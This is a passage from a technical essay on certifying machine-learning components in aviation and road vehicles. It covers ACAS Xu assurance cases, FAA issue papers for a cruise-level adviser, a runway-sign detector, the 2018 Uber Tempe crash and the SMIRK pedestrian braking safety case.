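Damour and colleagues also wrote an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It has about 120 elements and follows the objectives of ARP4754A, the predecessor of the aircraft development standard ARP4754B. Explicit reasoning links the claims to evidence, and a "defeater" records a circumstance in which a claim might fail. In the part about robustness, they claim that the developers have identified and mitigated every situation in which the network is wrong, and they cite the box checks and the safety net as support.

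Damour and colleagues compare the behaviour of the hybrid and the original tables in simulated encounters, because the standardised data may not be sufficient to demonstrate conformity. They enter this concern as a defeater against the argument that, because the authorities have recognised the standardised tables, a network that matches them needs no validation of its own.

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of argument into patterns, which are reusable outlines that other developers can fill in with their own evidence. They organised the patterns around the objectives of the standard that the joint EUROCAE and SAE working group was drafting, and applied them to ACAS Xu using the outputs of the machine learning process. They stress that they interpreted the draft freely and that parts of their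 work may have to change. The standard was still a draft three years later, when Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Because no authority had yet agreed to the objectives, the patterns are best read as practice for certification.

### Who validates the costs

The argument for the hybrid design does not justify the table itself, which is only as good as the decision problem it was computed from. Pagetti (2023) states the intended function as "the intruder should not enter in the ownship envelope". That requirement is absolute, but a Markov decision process minimises an expected cost, so somebody had to decide how much collision risk to accept in exchange for fewer unnecessary turns.

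With the invented costs from earlier, 1,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert, the system should advise a turn whenever it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. If a designer doubles the cost of an alert, the threshold rises to 0.2 percentage points, and the system no longer advises a turn in some encounters where it did before. Each of the two resulting tables is optimal for its own costs, so a solver cannot determine which to use, and a network could imitate either one perfectly. Even the real table does not meet the absolute statement, since it allowed near collisions in about 1.5 of every 10,000 simulated encounters.

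The designers have had to correct their formalisation once. Julian and colleagues report that the table produced many split advisories, in which the system issues a turn, reports "clear of conflict" while the threat remains, and then issues another turn. The designers updated the scores and began to measure the probability of a split. A network that copied the earlier table exactly would have had the same fault and still passed every check of its agreement with that table.

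In practice, several groups share the validation. Designers choose the costs and tune them against simulated encounters, a standards committee agrees on the tables, and the authorities recognise the result. Much of their evidence is aggregate rates, which depend on the encounters in the simulation. According to the 2016 work, its encounter set concentrates on near misses, so the reduction in alerts might not hold in ordinary traffic.

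Aggregate rates can also hide the kind of harm that certification is meant to exclude. Bak and Tran point out that developers commonly compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. By that measure, a system that prevents a hundred near collisions and causes one is a success. The tail chase, in which the ownship turns back into the intruder's path, would add one collision to the total. The people who set the cost function have to decide whether the intended behavior can include such a case before anyone can verify a table or a network against that intent.

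## A cruise-level adviser and a runway-sign reader under existing rules

Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the US avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, suggests an altitude to the pilot. As in ACAS Xu, a compact neural network replaces a conventional solution that takes a lot of computing, but here a wrong answer is only a poor suggestion, which the pilot can ignore. The function is therefore at level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets any objectives.

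Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, worked through a second function at level D, a detector for the signs beside runways and taxiways. The product is hypothetical, but they trained and tested a real network for it. Collins's engineers can run the old algorithm to find the right altitude for any input, but nobody has an equivalent algorithm for finding signs in images, so the sign reader's developers know the right answers only for the images they have labelled.

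### One project at a time

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to learn from individual applications before writing general rules for machine learning. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the agency asks developers to use the existing rules except where they prove inadequate, and to gain experience on low-risk functions first. It gives priority to models that stay fixed in service, which it calls "learned" models.

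The FAA expects the regulations, which are short and general, to be adequate for learned models. The problem is in the detailed guidance, which relies on traceability between levels of requirements. The FAA observes that with a learned model, the lower-level requirements are the trained algorithm itself, and the link to the requirements above it is broken. Turning the fixed network into code is still ordinary programming.

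The FAA deals with the gap through issue papers, in which it and one applicant agree on how a novel design can show compliance. It argues that AI applications vary too much for one kind of evidence to suit them all, and it plans to generalise after several projects. Early applicants therefore can't know in advance what evidence will be enough, and the FAA concedes that this uncertainty is a barrier to adoption.

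Collins was one of those early applicants. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told an industry panel that the goal was to test the certification path and that the function was not a new capability (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Testing the path took more than a year of work with the FAA.

The company opened the process with a white paper, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. It covered the network's architecture and intended use, including the ODD. It also explained where the training data came from, how engineers had curated them, and how they had trained the network, including their tools and parameter choices. Test results served as evidence that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several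 Technical Standard Orders, the agency's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

An issue paper settles how an applicant may show compliance; it is not a finding that the product complies. This account has three authors, one of whom works at Collins. It gives neither the size of the network nor any error figures, so outsiders can judge what kind of evidence the company offered but not how strong it was.

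The FAA held the network to the same assurance standard as conventional software doing the same job. The network did not get less scrutiny for being a small part of a larger software product, although a developer might argue that it should because, for instance, the surrounding software would catch an absurd altitude.

At level D that standard is not very demanding. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes level D software as a black box that developers test against its requirements while showing very little of the implementation and nothing about unintended functions. He says a neural network might also require the ODD, the training and verification data, and a basic description of the architecture. Collins's white paper contained much the same information.

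### A sign reader with only images behind it

The sign reader takes a 128-by-128-pixel image from a forward-facing camera. A network draws a box around each sign and classifies it as a mandatory instruction (red background) or information (yellow background). Ordinary character-recognition software then reads the text.

Dmitriev and colleagues imagine three products built around this network. In an electronic flight bag, it reads the sign aloud to a pilot who can see it anyway, which justifies level D. As a safety monitor, it warns a crew about to pass a "do not enter" sign and brakes the aircraft if they don't react. The researchers propose level C for this use because the pilot can override the network. On a fully autonomous aircraft, the signs help to determine where the aircraft goes, and the same network needs level B or A. The assurance level therefore depends on how the network is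 used. A company that moved it from the flight bag to the safety monitor would need more evidence, even though the network's error rate would be the same.

In a companion paper, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel had worked out how to fit such a network into DO-178C. The written requirements for the detector serve as high-level requirements. The trained network counts as the low-level requirements, meaning the detailed design from which programmers write code. Aviation developers already use executable models in this way, which provides a precedent. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the demands that a network cannot meet, above all tracing each part of the design to a requirement, do not apply. Dmitriev and his colleagues conclude that developers can meet all the objectives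 that do apply.

This reading of the standard is reasonable, but it works because the standard does not address the difficult point. It is evidence of how little level D requires, but hardly any evidence about neural networks. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge this and list traceability, coverage and verification of the model as problems that remain at higher levels. They also considered treating the weights as a parameter file, like a configuration table. Developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

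For the sign reader, they wrote requirements that anybody can check, although they picked the numbers arbitrarily. The system has to recognise signs less than 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, in normal light and clear visibility, and find at least 95% of them. They also counted the training images as part of the high-level requirements and had colleagues review the images for accuracy and consistency.

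Most of the images came from a flight simulator, which produced 500 usable images at four airports. The researchers added about 50 hand-labelled real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The detector did worse in the first tests than its training results had suggested, usually because there were too few images of some condition or because the simulator setup had put the labelled box in slightly the wrong place. The researchers fixed these faults and repeated the tests until the detector passed, with a final score above 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

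That score is weaker evidence than it looks. If each real image held one sign and the detector found all 50, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, so even a perfect score would fall just short of demonstrating the 95% requirement. The researchers had also corrected the model in response to failures on the simulated test images, which makes those images a less independent check. They say they wanted to demonstrate the concept and did not attempt exhaustive testing on real data.

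The measure also ignores false alarms. Dmitriev and colleagues call it average precision, but they define it as correct detections divided by true signs, which most practitioners would call recall. A detector that found every sign and reported ten more that did not exist would score 100%. A separate set of difficult images, some showing text on objects that are not signs, should reveal some of these false alarms. A false alarm is a nuisance in the flight bag, but it could cause the safety monitor to brake an aircraft.

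### Six characteristics of a trained model

The FAA is more interested in evidence about the deployed model than in the process that produced it, which is why it objects to the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of a trained model, listed by Bezzecchi and colleagues, and it expects applicants to use them to write requirements for each system.

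The table gives a sample requirement for each one, written for a cruise-level adviser. The requirements are illustrative and are not Collins's, and their numbers are invented. Suppose the adviser has four inputs (aircraft weight, air temperature, headwind and distance still to fly), each with a declared range. Together, these ranges form the ODD. The output is an altitude before rounding to a flight level, and "the algorithm" is the conventional one that the network replaces.

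| Characteristic | The FAA's meaning | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the data used to build the model | At every training point, the network is within 200 feet of the algorithm |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs, inside and outside the ODD | Inside the ODD, the network is always within 500 feet of the algorithm; outside it, the pilot sees no recommendation |
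| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in prediction | On new random inputs from the ODD, the average error is at most 100 feet |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | With 99% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 recommendations are more than 500 feet out |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | Between any input and the nearest training point, the output changes by at most 150 feet |
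| Data completeness | Data cover the whole domain of valid inputs | The training points form a grid with 50 values of each input |

The grid has 50⁴, or 6.25 million, points. If the algorithm took a tenth of a second for each, one processor could supply all the right answers in about a week. Three of the requirements then combine into a claim about every case. Let f(x) be the network's altitude for input x, g(x) the algorithm's, and z the nearest training point. Then

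|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(z)| + |f(z) − g(z)| + |g(z) − g(x)| ≤ 150 + 200 + 150 = 500 feet.

The first term comes from the sensitivity requirement and the middle one from precision, while completeness guarantees that z is nearby. The result has the form that certification requires, "for every x in D", and deriving it doesn't involve reading the network's weights. Cofer suggests analysing a network's gradients to bound its output between training points, which would cover the first term.

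The last term concerns the algorithm, so the engineers need to know that its output changes smoothly too, and it may not. Where two altitudes are almost equally good, a slight change in the wind can move the best altitude by thousands of feet, and the bound fails near that jump. There the engineers would have to rely on the statistical requirement. Supporting the confidence figure in the table takes 46,050 random inputs without an error above 500 feet. At a tenth of a second per input, the algorithm could check them in under an hour and a half.

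For the sign reader, the same confidence would take 46,050 independent signs. The simulator made about 30 labelled images a minute, so it could produce that many in roughly 26 hours, but they would be evidence only about simulated signs. Somebody would have to find and label real signs by hand. The bound has no counterpart for the sign reader, because there is no g for images, and the nearest training image in terms of pixels might show a similar taxiway without the sign.

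The FAA's definition of intended behaviour needs correcting before anyone bases a requirement on it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it classes a model's output as intended if the input is inside the ODD and unintended if it is outside. Suppose the adviser recommends 41,000 feet to an aircraft too heavy to climb above 35,000. As long as the weight, temperature, wind and distance are within their declared ranges, the recommendation counts as intended, even though nobody wanted it and no requirement calls for it. Cofer, by contrast, includes failures to generalise to inputs that are inside the ODD but between training points among unintended behaviours.

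The definition also fails outside the ODD. The sign reader's developers declared an ODD of normal light and clear visibility, then wrote tests for low light and poor visibility, in which the detector must either find the sign correctly or report nothing. A detector that reports nothing in low light is therefore behaving as they intended.

The FAA may mean only that the ODD marks where a developer must provide a correct answer, and that precision and expected error account for the mistakes. But expected error is an average, and a few dangerous recommendations would barely change it. The behaviour row in the table therefore counts any recommendation more than 500 feet from the algorithm's answer as unintended, wherever the input lies. The adviser's developers can test for this at any input they choose, while the sign reader's developers can test for wrong answers only on labelled images.

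### What changes at level C

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, upgraded the detector to level C for the version that can brake the aircraft, and this brought in the objectives that level D had spared them. They analysed 23. They report meeting 14 directly, covering 4 by testing the trained network in place of the finished code, and justifying 5 by the architecture of the system. Their own table of objectives gives the architecture as the reason for only four of those five:

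- identifying requirements that the design has introduced by itself, so that safety engineers can assess them
- tracing the low-level requirements to the high-level ones
- showing that the tests cover the low-level requirements
- showing that the tests run every statement in the code, which for a network is easy and uninformative.

The first three objectives require that an engineer be able to read the design. This list omits the fifth objective, which concerns how software components pass data and control to each other. The researchers expect conventional methods to satisfy it and left it out of the study.

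The architecture consists of two networks and a monitor. The second network is of a different type from the first, and a different person developed it in a different programming language, with images from a different simulator. If the two disagree about a sign's class, or their boxes overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that, with this protection, each network needs only level D although the system as a whole reaches level C. The design relies on the two networks making different mistakes, and it gives engineers no better understanding of either one.

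How much that helps depends on how independent the networks' mistakes are. If each network independently misses 1% of signs, both miss one sign in 10,000. If the second network also misses a tenth of the signs that the first misses, both miss one in 1,000. The monitor does not detect these shared misses because the networks agree. The researchers worked hard to keep the networks separate. They measured how much the boxes overlap but did not report how often both networks fail together.

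The researchers set the monitor's threshold at an overlap of 0.32, calculated as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area score 0.33 and pass. They chose this value to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. A safety requirement would instead be based on how misplaced a box can be before the aircraft brakes for the wrong sign or fails to brake for the right one.

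The two networks also share their written data requirements, so a condition missing from those requirements can be missing from both sets of images. Distance seems to be an example. The earlier requirement to recognise signs less than 75 metres away still stands, but the data requirements specify images taken from 10 to 16 metres. The researchers' tool for linking every image to the data requirements it satisfies would not reveal this gap, because the fault is in the requirements.

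The tool does show where the data are thin. In the published example, 48 of 552 images show snow. The data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, height and sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations, so at least 744 have no image. Not every combination is required, and each condition can look well covered even when many combinations are missing. The cruise-level adviser's grid has no missing combinations because of how it is constructed.

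The FAA notes that level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control, so low criticality doesn't always mean that a system only advises a pilot. A level D approval has to be interpreted in light of the aircraft and use it was granted for, and it does not establish that level D is sufficient for the same system on an airliner.

Time in service will not make up the difference either. A million flight hours without a harmful recommendation would be about 3,000 times too few to support the target for the most critical functions. That record would also make the network look safer than it is, since pilots would have ignored some bad suggestions without reporting them. The Collins project does give the next applicant a procedure and an agreed form of evidence, which is what the company and the FAA set out to get.

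Whether that evidence can be extended to higher levels depends largely on the function's complexity, which Cofer treats separately from its criticality. He thinks that developers could support even level A for a network with a small number of numerical inputs, each with known limits. They would need a full learning assurance process and a justification that no unintended behaviour exists, based on formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Level D did not require Collins to provide that justification, so the issue paper is no evidence that Collins could, but somebody might be able to provide it for a function like a cruise-level adviser. Cofer judges that complex networks cannot yet meet these objectives, and he regards vision as the hardest case. If the sign reader were approved at level D, its developers would still lack the same specification when they applied for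 level A.

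## Pedestrian detection: the 2018 Tempe crash and a research braking system

Like the developers of the runway-sign reader, developers of a pedestrian detector that can apply a car's brakes depend on labelled images for the right answers, and a wrong answer can kill someone. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of what the software computed before the impact.

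### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software assigned each detected object a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to follow that lane. "Other" objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's past positions and so could not determine which way the object was moving.

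The woman was crossing from the left. The software's picture of her changed as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
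| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, and the software tracked her until the collision. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and until the last second and a half it did not predict that she would be in the car's path. Each time the software changed her class, except the last, it treated her as stationary again. When a class lasted long enough for her movement to be taken into account, the software assigned her the goal of travelling along the left lane.

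At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far across for that to work. Avoiding her would now have required harder braking than the designers allowed. They had limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

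The failed predictions probably mattered more than the delay, although the delay is the most shocking part of the design. Going by the speeds and limits in the NTSB's account, braking immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 36 mph, because the deceleration could build up only slowly. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 46 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within the same limits, so it could have stopped just in time if the software had predicted then that the "bicycle" was crossing the road.

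The prediction failed partly because the system design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", in the words of NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation. According to the slightly more precise final report, the software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it might still predict a crossing from her observed speed as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Better perception might therefore have saved her, as might a rule that an object keeps its past positions when its class changes. Engineers could have written that rule in one sentence and tested it without images.

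The crossing was foreseeable. Uber had mapped the route itself and allowed testing there at night. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in a day, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. Decorative brickwork on the central reservation looked like a path, although signs next to it prohibited crossing. In effect, the designers had formalised what pedestrians are supposed to do, but the intent was presumably to avoid hitting people whether or not they follow the rules.

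There was little sign of the gap in Uber's accident record. In the year and a half before the Tempe crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Volvo's own emergency braking was also off, as it always was during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's.

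After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes. It then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through the new version. Uber reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But the developers knew which case they were correcting and had also made other changes, so the rerun is weak evidence of how the software would handle a crossing that nobody had anticipated.

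### Hazards without a malfunction

The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Much of what went wrong therefore falls outside ISO 26262, the established functional safety standard for road vehicles, which deals with malfunctions. The newer ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards from a system that works as designed but whose perception or design is inadequate.

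Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour and modify the function if the risk is unreasonable. They verify the system against known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known set. They also have to estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are. The search should find scenarios such as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though no process can guarantee it.

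In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through this process for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They published the code, the data and the whole safety case, which is rare and lets readers check their reasoning against their numbers.

ISO 21448 was still in draft at the time and left it to developers to decide what evidence would be enough. For the learned part of SMIRK, the researchers therefore followed a method called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. It has six stages:

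1. Decide what the safety case for the learned component has to cover, given the system around it.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the component.
3. Derive requirements on the data, then produce separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify the model on data that had no influence on its training.
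6. Integrate the model and test the whole system in its operating domain.

At each stage, developers also write part of an assurance case, using ready-made patterns. SMIRK's case has 34 items of evidence, even though the system does only one thing in very easy conditions.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that safety requirements in AMLAS are always about the model's performance and robustness. AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, which for SMIRK came from the SOTIF process. The Tempe crash suggests that AMLAS relies on other processes to make those system requirements complete. If the Tempe car's requirements had not mentioned people who cross away from crosswalks, developers could have completed all six AMLAS stages for its pedestrian classifier and still had a system that assigned such people no goal.

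### From a hazard to a test result

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a simple country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead. The road has a single lane with clear markings and open green fields on both sides. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The Tempe crash happened at night on a city street, far outside this domain.

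In a workshop, the researchers identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the result is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. They covered both hazards in one system requirement: SMIRK shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

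The "if" half became a requirement that the learned detector identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios whenever the radar indicates that the car will reach an object in less than four seconds. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in that time, which is within the 80-metre range that the researchers used for most of their numerical targets. One target is to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Others concern robustness, such as identifying pedestrians whatever their appearance.

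The researchers derived 20 data requirements from these, and a table links most of the 20 to the detector requirements they support. For example, the images must show every type of pedestrian in the ODD and cover distances from 10 to 100 metres, and each box drawn around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger than necessary.

The simulator had eight human figures, and the researchers ran each through the same 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, angle and distance. They trained the detector on only three: a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in business clothes. They set aside three others for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not worked on the model verified it on about 209,000 images.

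Within 50 metres, the detector alone missed a pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%, which is far below the 7% limit. However, its results for ghost detections were less favourable.

### A monitor for unfamiliar inputs

The "only if" half of the system requirement led to a separate component. SMIRK must reject inputs that do not resemble its training data, such as a traffic cone that the detector has mistaken for a person. The researchers used an autoencoder for this, which is a network that learns to compress images and then rebuild them. SMIRK's version reduces the part of the picture around a detected pedestrian to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of what went in, and reconstructs the picture from them. Because it has practised only on its training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the picture has d pixel values xⱼ and the reconstruction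 has values x′ⱼ, the error is

e(x) = (1/d) Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²,

and SMIRK rejects the input if e(x) is above 0.004.

When the researchers fed whole images to the monitor, the background obscured the objects, so they switched to the area the detector had marked and stretched it to a standard shape. The monitor could not reliably tell cylinders from people closer than 10 metres, so they turned it off at that range. A few hand-written rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, provide a final plausibility check. Far larger sets of logical rules exist for road scenes.

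SMIRK brakes only if the detector finds a pedestrian and the monitor accepts the input. The monitor can prevent braking but never start it, so it doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian. The verification results show the monitor's benefits and drawbacks. Except in the row on sequences, the percentages are shares of all images in the stated range, including those without a pedestrian.

| Target | Detector alone | With monitor |
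|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m: at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m: at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK fails its target for false detections without the monitor but meets it easily with the monitor. None of the simple shapes that stood in for other objects is then accepted as a pedestrian, but the number of misses within 50 metres rises from 165 to 2,927.

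The last row of the table has a flaw. Under the written requirement, the system may miss the pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences. Borg and colleagues tested against a limit of 3% and concluded that SMIRK had met the requirement. Under the 1% limit, the detector alone passes and the complete system fails. This may be a simple slip, but traceability is supposed to catch such slips, and the requirement had been through a formal inspection.

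The results by subgroup show who bears the cost of the monitor.

| Group in the verification data | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor | Share missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 0.1% |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 3.8% |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 6.4% |
| Pedestrians at the edge of the picture | 165 | 226 | 21.9% |

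The child has the worst figures of the three people, but nearly all of the misses occurred when the child was more than 80 metres away and only a few pixels high. Within 80 metres, the complete system missed the child in about 0.6% of images. The researchers considered children the most troublesome group, so they checked the child's results separately against the main targets, and the system met them.

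The construction worker should have been checked in the same way. The monitor caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were in images of him. Each of the three figures went through the same scenarios, so he should account for about a third of the images at that distance, or roughly 30,000. The monitor alone therefore made SMIRK miss him in more than 8% of nearby images, which is above the 7% limit. The overall rate of 3.2% does not show this because the monitor rarely affected detection of the other two figures.

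The monitor probably rejected the pedestrian because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. If so, it worked as intended, since he did not resemble the training data. The two requirements on the learned component contradict each other for any pedestrian who looks unfamiliar, because SMIRK must both identify him whatever his appearance and reject him. The data requirements did not prevent this, because the data set as a whole contains every type of pedestrian in the ODD, even though the training set does not.

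With only eight figures, the researchers had to choose between varied training data and an independent test. Adding the construction worker to the training images would be an obvious fix, but testing on him would then mostly measure what the system had memorized.

Tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. The researchers reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25. Only four involved the construction worker, and four successes in four independent tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. A failure would also be hard to recover from, because SMIRK treats an object it has rejected once as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter.

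The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios, once at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second. Both counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. That is defensible when a person starts 20 metres away and runs towards the car, since no braking system could have stopped the car in time. But it means the pass rate does not measure how many collisions SMIRK prevents.

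### How far the SMIRK case reaches

Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. All its data come from a simulator in which almost nothing varies except the clouds. Its negative examples, the training images without pedestrians, show empty roads and cylinders, whereas real ones would contain dogs, road signs, parked bicycles and thousands of other things. The researchers say it is an open question how to specify negative examples for simulated data. All the simulated pedestrians also have the same radar signature. Since SMIRK uses the camera only after the radar has detected an object, more realistic signatures could change the system test results.

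The researchers expect the requirements to carry over to real cars better than the data and the deployment tests would. That seems right for the form of the requirements, but less so for the numbers. They took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it was achievable, rather than deriving it from an acceptable rate of deaths.

The project's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. A real product would need that record, because someone has to be answerable for each decision in its safety case.

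### What counts as a pedestrian

In practice, SMIRK defines a pedestrian as anything that looks like one of eight upright figures. The researchers openly state that it excludes people sitting or lying on the road. The figures also don't include a woman pushing a bicycle, as the victim of the Tempe crash was. Uber's software had classes for both pedestrians and bicycles, but this did not help because she had features of both and the software kept changing its classification of her.

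A car could avoid having to classify pedestrians by braking for any sufficiently large object in its path. Uber's decision to keep an object's past positions whatever its class is a partial step in that direction. This approach works well for the "if" half of SMIRK's system requirement, since it covers any person on a collision course, but not for the "only if" half, because someone still has to decide which objects justify an emergency stop. An autoencoder trained on three people is a poor substitute for that judgement.

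Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed using human perception as the reference instead of trying to define the object. They require that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision about it, the change should not affect the machine's decision either. People can recognise a car through a fair amount of frost on the lens, so a vision system that replaces a person should too.

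To make this testable, they need a measure of how much an image has changed. They base it on visual information fidelity (VIF), an established score for how much of the visual information in an image survives a change. The visual change is 1 − VIF, or zero if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. With about 2,000 participants, they then estimated how large the change can become before people's performance suffers. They did this for eight changes, among them blur, brightness, contrast and frost. For frost the limits lead to two requirements:

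- Up to a visual change of 0.84, the system must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals.
- Up to a visual change of 0.91, adding frost must not reduce the share of images on which the system keeps its original answer.

Engineers need labelled images to check accuracy, but they can check whether an answer has changed without them. The requirement on unchanged answers is therefore easy to test on large amounts of video from real roads, but a system that is consistently wrong would pass it. The accuracy requirement is also relative, so a detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in both clear and frosted images meets it. Both requirements therefore need an absolute target as well, such as SMIRK's 7%.

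The proposal justifies a threshold that would otherwise be arbitrary, in terms a regulator or a jury could understand. Hu and colleagues also found reliability gaps in image classifiers that existing methods had missed, because those methods mostly test changes too small for people to notice. But their participants judged pictures of cars, and a pedestrian at 80 metres is much smaller than a car and may disappear in far less frost. The limits would need new trials before anyone applied them to SMIRK.

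SMIRK's construction worker also shows a gap in the method. Any driver would recognise him, and high-visibility clothing is designed to make that easier. Yet a system could meet every requirement and still reject him, because the requirements compare an image with an altered version of itself, and none of the eight alterations changes what a person is wearing.

Human performance is a less useful reference in conditions where people also fail. Suppose that drivers can recognise a pedestrian in dark clothes at 30 metres on an unlit road, but the car needs 45 metres to stop. A requirement based on human performance would not require detection beyond 30 metres, so a system could meet it and still hit everyone a human driver would have hit. Certification covers all the conditions in the ODD, including those in which people cannot see well enough. Developers can exclude such conditions from the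 ODD, make the car drive more slowly in them, or set a stricter requirement based on stopping distance and sensor capability. Human vision is an unnecessarily low standard for lidar at night, because lidar supplies its own light.

In Tempe, the human reference would have been demanding enough if the NTSB is right that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, but it would have covered only part of the failure. A person who sees a woman walking across a road expects her to keep walking, however they classify the object she is pushing. Requirements about single images don't cover that expectation, and Uber's software lost it each time her classification changed.

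### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full international standard.

In its summary of the draft, ISO describes a framework for the whole life of a system. Developers derive safety requirements for the function, consider whether the data are good and complete enough, and use the system's architecture to control failures. They then verify and validate the result and assemble the evidence for an assurance argument, which has to support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk. The SMIRK team followed a similar process with ISO 21448 and AMLAS, and SMIRK's monitor would count as one of the architectural measures.

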